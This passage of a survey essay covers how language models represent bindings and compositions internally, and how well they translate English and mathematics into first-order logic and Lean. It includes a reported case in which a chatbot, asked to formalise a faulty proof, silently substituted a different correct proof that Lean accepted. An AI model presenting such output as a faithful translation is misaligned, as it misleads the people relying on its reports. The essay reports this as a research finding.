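where p, l and r are the items that position, word and pointer pick out. N is a bell curve around p, whose width σ is greatest towards the middle of the list. A square bracket is 1 if the condition in it holds and 0 otherwise. The weights w, u and v come from fitting the formula to part of the data, and u and v also depend on the place in the list. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's probabilities for the answers agreed with those of a small language model, Gemma 2, at 0.95 on swaps it had not been fitted to. A formula with position alone scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for treating all the items as equally likely.

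This account of one thing a network does is explicit, readable and accurate, but it differs from the rule a logician would write, which would be to find the pair containing Tim and return the other member. Filler would not affect that rule, but with 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the network's information about position almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first group.

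### Removing a hat from the wrong box

The bindings in these experiments do not change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) returned to changing situations, using texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of the boxes and then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The network has to complete a sentence like "Box 1 contains the".

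If a language model kept something like Heim's file cards, its state at the end of the text should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained probes on that state in the 13-billion-weight CodeLlama. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes identified the right box less than 30% of the time (chance is about 12%). Other probes tested only whether an object was in the box mentioned in the final sentence, and they were right nearly 90% of the time (chance is 50%). The network therefore collects the information it needs when the question arrives, rather than updating a record of the situation as it reads. It also does not work through the instructions in order from layer to layer.

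The internal states of BART and T5 may have looked more like file cards partly because these models process a whole passage at once, so the state at a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to the beaker later. In a network that processes text left to right, later words don't change the state at an earlier word.

For "remove", the researchers found a mark that the network attaches to the object, which makes the object a less likely answer later on. Probes could also read from the box number which box the object had left. But erasing the mark at the object brought the object back into the answers, and erasing the information at the box number did not, so the network does not use the box number for this. "Remove the hat from Box 0" should result in

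¬In(hat, Box 0).

The network instead behaves roughly as if the result were

¬∃b In(hat, b),

that is, as if the hat were no longer in any box. The original test could not expose the difference, because no object ever occurred in two boxes. Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of text on which the network should go wrong, and wrote 300 examples of each. The table shows how often it left out an object that should have been in the answer:

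| Text | CodeLlama, 13 billion weights | Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. "Remove the hat from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| There are pills in Boxes 0 and 3. "Remove the pill from Box 0." What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The peach leaves Box 1 and then goes into Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark at one layer corrected 66% of CodeLlama's errors in the first case and 73% in the second, but only 24% in the third, where the order of the instructions also matters. This is indirect evidence about negation, because the word involved is "remove" rather than "not". But the error concerns scope, meaning how much a negative statement covers, and the network's shortcut differs from the correct formula in that respect.

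### From a book to its author's birth year

A network that follows the form of friend(parent(amber)) has to work out the parent before the friend. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) looked for this middle step when models answer questions about facts from training. For instance, after ten examples, the network is given the title *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and has to reply 1971, the birth year of the book's author, John Boyne.

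Researchers used the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to a state from an earlier layer to show which words the network would rank highest if it stopped there. When the task was to give the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus", the middle step was clear, with "authentic" rising in the ranking before "auténtico". When the task was to give the birth year of a film's director, the director's name never appeared. The clarity of the middle step differed even between adding 10 and doubling and adding 100 and doubling. In 82% of the correct answers from a small Llama 3 model, the trace of the middle step was either strong or almost absent.

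The arrangement of the vectors best predicted whether the middle step showed. For some tasks, adding one fixed vector to the vector for any input gives a vector close to the one for the answer. The better this worked for a task, the less the middle step showed, and this relation accounted for about 65% of the variation between tasks. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that what a network learns well enough in training becomes a basic operation, and that the network composes operations only for the rest. Similarly, a grammarian might enter "kick the bucket" in the dictionary as one long word.

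A missing trace does not prove that the middle step never happened, since the logit lens detects only states that resemble the network's vocabulary. The researchers got similar results with a second method and with interventions. They did not test whether answers that go through a middle step generalise better to new combinations, which is the main reason the step matters. The networks they tested could often do each step separately but not both together. Llama 3 with one billion weights failed on 72% of the questions whose steps it could do separately, and the version with 405 billion failed on 39%. GPT-4o failed on 49%, and o4-mini, a system from early 2025 that reasons in steps before answering, failed on 18%.

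A network can sometimes take shortcuts when it uses facts from training. For example, a film's title may have appeared near its director's birth year many times in the training data, so the network could link the two without identifying the director. Skipping that step would be harder in a new situation, such as a randomly generated world like Amber's. Khandelwal and Pavlick did not examine such cases.

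### Writing a state as an equation

While the accounts so far each explain one operation, a more ambitious project is to write a network's whole state for a sentence as an explicit structure. Around 1990 Paul Smolensky proposed a way to do this, the tensor product representation. It uses one vector for each filler, such as a word, and one for each role, such as subject or object. It combines a filler with its role by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, then adds the results for all the pairs to represent the sentence.

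Suppose that the vectors are chef = (2, 1) and actor = (4, 3), and that the roles are subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "The chef will see the actor" becomes a grid with the rows

(2, 4)

(1, 3).

The first column is the chef and the second is the actor. "The actor will see the chef" swaps the columns, so the two sentences have different matrices, whereas adding the word vectors would give (6, 4) for both. Multiplying each row by the vector for the subject role, (1, 0), gives 2 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2 and 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1, which is the vector for the chef. The subject can still be recovered when the role vectors are not as simple as (1, 0) and (0, 1), provided that none of them is a linear combination of the others.

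McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, tested whether networks learn such representations by themselves. They trained recurrent networks, an older type, to read up to six digits and repeat them. They then fitted tensor products to the networks' internal states and used these in place of the part of the network that reads. The rest of the network repeated over 99% of the sequences correctly when the roles recorded each digit's place from both the start and the end, 87% when they recorded it only from the start, and 11% when they recorded it only from the end. A network that read the digits along the branches of a tree needed roles for positions in the tree.

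Networks trained on real sentences were less structured. The researchers fitted tensor products to four of them, and on most tasks a version that gave every word the same role, and so ignored word order, worked about as well as the structured versions. A network that repeats digits must record their order, but the sentence networks could apparently perform most of their tasks with little more than a list of words.

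Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, repeated the exercise with recent language models: Qwen3, OLMo 2 and GPT-OSS, with 8 to 20 billion weights. All the sentences had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The researchers used the state at the full stop, which *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) also found to capture the content of the preceding sentence. The equation was

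state ≈ W(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b,

where ⊗ is the multiplication described above, and W and b are numbers learned in the fitting. It accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the language models' states, and for more than 90% in networks built to represent whole sentences.

In this equation, "actor" has the same vector as subject and as object, and only the role differs, as Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about "John loves Mary" requires of a structured mind. Zhang and McCoy calculated separate probes for the subject, verb and object from one fitted equation. These were about as accurate as probes trained specifically for each, which showed that the shared vectors were more than a convenience of the notation. In an exploratory test, the equation also worked for combinations of word and role that they had left out of the fitting.

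Zhang and McCoy also used it to predict the effect of swaps. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should continue with "actor". Copying in states from a text about a linguist changes the answer to "linguist" if the researchers choose the right layer and word. Zhang and McCoy instead calculated the new state by exchanging the two occupations in the subject role. The effects closely matched those of real swaps across all layers and words, with correlations above 0.999.

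That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the calculation starts from a real state and changes only the part that depends on the subject, so whatever the equation fails to capture stays in place. The test shows that the equation describes the exchange of one word very well, but not that the network would still produce normal text if its states were replaced with ones calculated from the equation. Zhang and McCoy also chose the words and roles themselves, and every sentence had the same form, with "the" before both nouns. In principle roles can be positions in a tree, as in the digit experiment, but nobody in these studies fitted such an equation to "Every student read a book" in a large language model, where the equation would have to include scope.

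### Rough rules or many shortcuts

One can describe a language model with these properties as an approximate symbolic system, with variables, values and roles, that follows the correct rules but makes random mistakes. One can also describe it as a collection of partial mechanisms that look like rules on simple examples. If the first description is right, mistakes should become more common as texts get longer and harder, but should not favour a particular logical error. If the second is right, the model should fail systematically wherever its shortcuts and the rules give different answers.

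The experiments contain both kinds of error. Confusing an item with its neighbour in a long list looks like noise, but forgetting the hat in Box 3 does not. Tang and colleagues predicted that error from the mechanism before they tested for it. Also, if the network followed the form of a sum, two sums of the same form should leave similar traces, and they did not. On balance the second description fits better, though some of the parts are reusable, as symbols are. Tags from one kind of text work in another, and a word's vector serves in more than one role.

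Larger language models may behave differently. Tags became more reliable as models grew, and the error about the peach nearly disappeared between 13 and 70 billion weights, although the one about the hat still occurred half the time. None of these experiments on internal states used a model with more than 72 billion weights, and most used models that newer ones have since replaced. Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that people are systematic in some cases and rely on habit in others. A mixture of mechanisms could therefore resemble human understanding quite well but still be a poor candidate for an implicit formalism, which needs rules that apply whatever the words are.

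Most of the experiments also required the network to answer immediately. A system that first writes "The author is John Boyne" can use the name in its text to find the year, whether or not its internal states would have contained the name.

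## How well do language models translate ordinary language into explicit formal languages?

Language models can write formulas regardless of what rules they contain. The claim that they make explicit formalisation practicable therefore depends on whether those formulas are correct and whether anyone can tell, not on what researchers find in the models' internal states.

### From a sentence to a solver

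Suppose that a user wants to know whether "Ann read a book" follows from "Every student read a book" and "Ann is a student". A typical system works in four steps:

1. A language model translates each sentence into a formula, such as ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y))) for the one about every student.
2. A parser checks that the formulas are well formed. The brackets must match, every variable must belong to a quantifier, and Read must always take two arguments.
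3. If a check fails, the program sends the error message back to the language model, which tries again.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, receives the premises and the negation of the conclusion. Here it finds a contradiction, so the conclusion follows.

In mathematics, researchers call this translation autoformalisation, and the target is usually the language of a proof checker such as Lean, which takes the place of the solver. The semantic parsers of the 2000s also produced formulas for a machine to process, but researchers had to train each parser on hundreds of formulas about one database, whereas a language model often needs only instructions and a few examples.

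The main attraction of using a solver is that it makes no mistakes in reasoning. But Clark and Katz (2026) point out in *FOL-Proof* that the errors then occur in the translation instead. Language models choose the wrong quantifier, drop a "not", leave out a premise, or add a condition that is not in the text, and the solver reasons correctly from the wrong formula.

### Scores and faulty answer keys

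The two standard collections of English sentences paired with first-order formulas are FOLIO and MALLS. Experts wrote FOLIO, which has 487 short stories with conclusions to test against them. GPT-4 wrote the 28,000 pairs in MALLS, and people checked 1,000 of them for use as a test set. In the papers that introduced the collections, GPT-4 scored 52% on FOLIO, or 62% with worked examples, and about 80% on MALLS.

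*Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the conflict to the scoring. FOLIO's test counts a translation as correct if its formulas lead to the right verdict on the conclusion, so a translation with one bad formula out of six can score the same as one with six bad formulas. MALLS treats each predicate as true or false and scores the share of true/false combinations on which two formulas agree. A correct translation of "Every country located in EU is an EU country" scores only 7/8 if it uses one predicate, CountryInEU, instead of two. A formula about some country scores a perfect 1 against the same formula about every country, because the method ignores quantifiers.

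The instructions for the people who checked MALLS were also wrong. They allowed ∃x (Turtle(x) → (Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))) as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". That formula is true if anything exists that is not a turtle.

Brunello and his co-authors instead gave each language model the symbols to use, with their meanings, and used a solver to check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to the reference. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning system from early 2025, got 94% right on sentences from a logic course and 80% on FOLIO. In a harder test, models had to rank several formulas by closeness to the sentence, with the two equivalent ones at the top and the two negations at the bottom. o3-mini did this correctly 82–89% of the time, depending on the collection, and GPT-4o-mini only 32–44%.

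Even these scores were too low, because some of the reference formulas were wrong. In an audit of 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found errors in 42.5% and 42% of the formulas. For "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities", the MALLS formula had the implication backwards. In 17.8% of the FOLIO items and 51% of the MALLS items, the English allowed more than one defensible formula, but the collection accepted only one. The auditors corrected the formulas and the lists of symbols and tested three language models again. The table shows the percentage of formulas that were equivalent to the reference:

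| Language model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | FOLIO, corrected and unambiguous | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected | MALLS, corrected and unambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31 billion weights) | 50.9 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 66.0 | 86.0 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3 (30 billion) | 47.5 | 58.5 | 65.0 | 52.1 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 65.3 |

The strongest of the three systems gained the most, presumably because it had most often been right when the answer key was wrong. The FOLIO scores are lower partly because a story of about six sentences counts as one item, so one mistake makes the whole story count as wrong. The three systems were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the best current ones probably do better.

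### Who chooses the symbols?

These tests gave the language model its vocabulary, which is a large part of the work. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, give three formulas for "Every student passed some exam":

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Exam(y) ∧ Passed(x, y)))

∀x (Student(x) → PassedSomeExam(x))

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y ∃g (Exam(y) ∧ Grade(x, y, g) ∧ Sufficient(g)))

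All three formulas can be correct. The one with PassedSomeExam is useless if the next sentence is about which exam Ann passed, and only the one with Grade can express that she got a B. They therefore argue that a formula can only be judged relative to a list of symbols, an explanation of each symbol in ordinary words, and any background axioms. Most researchers ask the language model for the formula alone. According to the same survey, nobody has directly evaluated how well systems choose the symbols.

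Montague left "student" as a numbered constant, and Cyc's staff spent decades writing axioms about such constants. A language model can supply an explanation of Student and an axiom like ∀x (Student(x) → Person(x)) in seconds, which is an advance in coverage. But the explanation is in English, so the formula is exact in its logical structure but not in what its predicates mean.

### Notations that few people use

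Notations that only linguists use are a harder test than first-order logic, which is common in textbooks and on the web. In 2023 Allyson Ettinger and colleagues found that GPT-4 and its predecessors could imitate the format of Abstract Meaning Representation and often identified the main event and its participants, but almost never produced a fully correct graph. Gašper Beguš and colleagues asked language models for linguistic analyses, such as drawing the syntactic tree of a sentence or finding the rule behind a pattern of sounds. OpenAI's o1, which reasons in steps before answering, did far better than the others. Drawing trees and producing meaning graphs are different tasks, so comparing the two results does not show progress on either. Both studies also tested systems that are now old.

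Xu and Wang (2025), in *Investigating the (De)Composition Capabilities of Large Language Models...*, invented a notation so that no language model could have seen it in training. It has ten functions for working with tables, named f0 to f9. For instance, f0 picks the rows in which a column exceeds some value, and f3 finds the kth-largest value in a column. The language models had to translate 323 questions, each of which required four functions. In one condition they saw three worked examples that between them used all the functions needed, and had to infer from these what each function did. In the other they also saw a simple example of each function. The table shows the percentage of correct translations:

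| Language model | Three worked examples | Also a simple example of each function |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.0 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.4 | 94.7 |
| Mistral Large | 76.8 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion weights) | 74.9 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 68.7 | 86.7 |

All five systems were better at combining symbols they understood than at working out what the symbols meant. In both conditions, the most common mistake was to write the right arguments after the wrong function name. Misleading names also affected the results. The systems date from 2024, but the experiment gives designers of new formal languages reason to doubt that a language model will learn one from a few examples. A full description of each symbol removes most of the difficulty.

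### Mathematics

In 2022 Yuhuai Wu and colleagues showed that language models could translate mathematics into the language of a proof checker, Isabelle, with only a few examples in the prompt and no training for the task. The models translated 25.3% of a sample of competition problems perfectly. Training a theorem-proving program on automatically translated problems, including imperfect translations, raised its success rate on a standard test from 29.6% to 35.2%.

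By autumn 2026, AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of major results. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and that a similar result holds for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. It published Lean versions of both proofs, so anyone can run the checker on them without having to trust the AI system that wrote them.

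Mathematics suits autoformalisation because mathematicians make explicit much of what ordinary language leaves the reader to work out. Terms such as "compact" and "continuous" have agreed definitions, and Lean's library contains exact versions of them. A theorem's meaning does not depend on who states it or to whom. If a translation is wrong, the resulting statement is often false, so attempts to prove it fail and reveal the mistake.

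Language models still have difficulty stating theorems correctly in formal languages. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an attempt to have language models formalise a whole logic textbook. On one of its autoformalisation tasks, the best systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.7, passed 20.3% of the items, and the weakest passed 2.1%. On one of the proving tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 74.5% within 20 rounds of attempts. The tasks differ, but these results are a reason not to judge how well a system translates by how well it finds proofs.

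Another difficulty with questions is that Lean checks assertions, so the translator must know the answer before turning "What is the largest value of f?" into "The largest value of f is 7". *Sage* (2026) treats this as a conflict between keeping the form of the question and keeping its meaning. One can state in Lean only that a largest value exists, but a proof of that need not reveal the value.

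### What the checker leaves unchecked

The proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. It has no access to the sentence that the statement came from. Take the simple claim "n − 1 + 1 = n". In Lean, one could write

```
theorem example_one (n : ℕ) : n - 1 + 1 = n
```

where ℕ is the type of natural numbers, 0, 1, 2 and so on. The statement is well formed, and Lean accepts it as something to prove. But no natural number is less than 0, so Lean's designers defined 0 − 1 as 0. For n = 0 the left-hand side is 0 − 1 + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1, and the statement is false. A student who wrote the equation on paper meant ordinary subtraction, for which it is always true.

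This mistake is easy to discover because no proof exists. The same convention can also make an unwanted statement true. "n − m ≥ 0" holds for all natural numbers in Lean, although 3 − 5 is negative in school arithmetic, so a prover given this statement will prove it. Such mismatches between number types are common. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of Lean specifications for computer programs, classifies the faults in 80 problems. Hazards of the Lean language, including this one, affected 48 of them.

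*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives an example from calculus, the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One Lean version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty, which makes the statement false, since an empty set has no maximum. Another version swaps two quantifiers. The right conclusion is

∃x ∀y f(y) ≤ f(x),

where x and y range over the set. There is a single point x at which f is at least as large as everywhere else. The swapped conclusion is

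∀y ∃x f(y) ≤ f(x).

The swapped version states that for each y there is some point at which f is at least as large as it is at y, which is trivially true because y itself is such a point. The two versions differ in the same way as the same-book and any-book readings. A prover that succeeds with the swapped version gives no sign that anything is wrong.

Even when the theorem is right, the formal proof may not be a translation of the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot running on GPT-6 a faulty proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof relied on the incorrect factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took that as confirmation of the written proof would have been misled. The usual procedure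 encourages such mismatches because the system revises its proof until Lean accepts it, without comparing the result with the original text.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. A lemma in the written paper bounds m derivatives of one function by using m + 4 derivatives of another, whereas the corresponding Lean result needs m + 5, so it assumes more and is weaker. Another estimate differs in both its form and its proof. These differences do not cast doubt on the theorem, because Lean has verified it through its own version of the proof, but someone who wants to use the lemma exactly as the paper states it cannot rely on the Lean code. Language models can help find such differences as well as introduce them. When the researchers told GPT-6 that they suspected a mismatch, it described both differences in about three minutes.

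### Why there is no formal test of fidelity

When a language model formalises ordinary language, choosing the wrong reading often produces no error. Suppose that a teacher who set one novel for the term writes "Every student read a book", meaning that they all read the same one. The model returns a formula for the more common reading, which allows the students to have read different books, and does not mention the other reading. The formula is well formed, so the solver accepts it. If someone then asks whether there is a book that all the students read, the solver answers that this does not follow. The answer is correct for the formula but wrong for what the teacher meant.

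*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a formula sound if it allows only situations the writer intends, and complete if it allows all of them. If the teacher means the same-book reading, the any-book formula is complete but not sound, because it also allows Ann to have read only *Emma* and Ben only *Dracula*. If she means the any-book reading, the same-book formula is sound but not complete.

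A solver can often compare two formulas, but it cannot compare a formula with what the teacher means, because only she knows that. If she wrote down her meaning exactly enough for a machine to check the translation against it, she would already have formalised the sentence herself. Judging a translation's fidelity therefore means comparing a formula with something that has no agreed formal meaning.

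In a related result, Bastounis and colleagues have proved that resolving all the ambiguities a faithful translator of mathematical texts might meet is harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no computer program can solve in general. For example, a text may refer to "the smallest solution" of an equation in whole numbers, which makes sense only if the equation has a solution, and no general procedure can determine this for every such equation. The result rules out a perfect translator for every possible text, but most theorems do not contain such ambiguities, and human translators face the same difficulty.

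### Substitutes for a test

Researchers can't test fidelity directly, so they check it indirectly, most often by back-translation. A language model turns the formula back into English, and a person or another language model compares the result with the original. This fails on the teacher's sentence, because "Every student read a book" is a natural English rendering of both formulas. According to *FormalRx* (2026), back-translation often has low recall, since translating back into English can hide an error made during formalisation.

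*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step. After translating a rule into a formula and back into English, the language model formalises the new English, and a solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. For rules that failed this check, the original and reconstructed English differed in meaning 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as for rules that passed. Failure is a useful warning, but the check won't catch a mistake that the model makes in both formulas.

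Comparing several translations has the same weakness. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes sampling many formulas from a language model and discarding those that fail an equivalence check against the English. Disagreement between samples can reveal an ambiguity. But if the model produces the any-book reading every time, all the samples agree and the teacher's meaning never appears. Unlike translations by several strangers, samples from one model are not independent evidence. Rewording the sentence can help, since *CAM-Bench* (2026) notes that similar paraphrases of one statement sometimes lead to different formalisations.

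Another way to check a translation is to test the formula's consequences. This is possible with FOLIO because it labels each conclusion as true, false or uncertain given the story. In the audit of FOLIO, the solver's verdict from the original formulas disagreed with the label in only 18% of cases, although 42.5% of the items contained a wrong formula. The two percentages do not count quite the same things, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. Many wrong formulas lead to the right verdict, for instance because the faulty part plays no role in the argument. Testing consequences is therefore better for finding particular errors than for showing that a translation is correct.

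Language models can also judge fidelity. In the audit, when Gemma 4 judged a formula correct, it was right more than 97% of the time, and it rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO formulas, so it works well as a filter. In a simulation with a perfect reviewer, checking 20% of the FOLIO formulas, suspicious ones first, raised accuracy to 90%, compared with 76% when the order was random. For MALLS, checking 5% was enough to reach 90%. Clark and Katz, however, found that such judges did substantially worse than their own method, described below, on tests that included deliberately altered formulas. Using the judge to train the translator adds a further risk. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same prompt for a language-model judge to check the training data, to reward the system during training, and to measure its final performance, so an error the judge misses would go unnoticed at all three stages.

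People remain the last resort, and they make mistakes too. Experts wrote FOLIO's formulas and people had checked the MALLS test items, yet about four in ten items were wrong. In the audit, two reviewers trained in logic disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items about whether the original formula was correct, and on 10.2% and 13%, respectively, about whether the sentence was ambiguous, before settling every case by discussion. Disagreement about ambiguity is more troubling, because a reviewer who notices only one reading has no reason to ask the writer which one she meant.

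### Adding a grammar

A more independent check needs a system that does not make a language model's mistakes. Clark and Katz's program, FOL-Proof, analyses the English sentence with the English Resource Grammar, which linguists wrote by hand. It works out every order of scope the analysis allows and turns each into a formula by fixed rules. A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these. The program certifies the formula if it finds a match and rejects it if it has checked every possibility without finding one. If the search is incomplete or the sentence contains a construction the rules do not cover, the program abstains.

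Across tens of thousands of formulas, the program's verdicts were almost always right. When Clark and Katz used it to choose which formulas to send to a solver, every answer the combined system gave was correct. These figures exclude cases in which the program abstained, so they are evidence of its reliability but not its coverage. The program also helped the language model repair rejected formulas. The model repaired 4.8% of them without feedback from the program, 22.8% with feedback, and 62.6% when the program also showed it the closest formula from the grammar.

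The grammar allows both readings of "Every student read a book", so FOL-Proof certifies either formula. It catches a translation that no reading supports, such as one about some student rather than every student, but it cannot catch one that adopts, without saying so, a reading the teacher did not intend. Since the program has both formulas, a version of it could show them to her and ask which she meant.

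In *From Dependency to Compositionality*, Pareschi (2026) proposes using combinatory categorial grammar, the typed grammar behind both Boxer and Wei's system, to interpret what language models write. A reader can trace every part of the resulting formula to a word or a rule, which is impossible when a language model produces the formula directly. Pareschi does not claim that language models use this grammar internally.

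An existing parser and a set of hand-written meaning templates produced well-formed logical forms for 97.7% of 2,922 sentences written by four language models. With an older set of templates, the figure was only 40.3%, largely because those templates mishandled commas, hyphens and possessives. Pareschi did not measure whether the logical forms were faithful to the sentences. The templates still have trouble with coordination and with quantifiers such as "most". If a sentence has several readings, the method produces a set of formulas, and a separate step must choose among them.

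A formula that is correct in this sense can still be false. "The Aztec god Zeus loved Europa" has a correct derivation, but the formula contains the separate claim that Zeus is Aztec, which a program can look up and find to be wrong. Pareschi suggests a similar comparison for computer code. A language model would first describe in plain English what its program will do, the user would approve the description, and the grammar would turn it into a formal specification to compare with the code. The user would need to read only the English. Nobody has built this system yet, and Pareschi points out that the comparison would not detect a requirement missing from both the description and the code.
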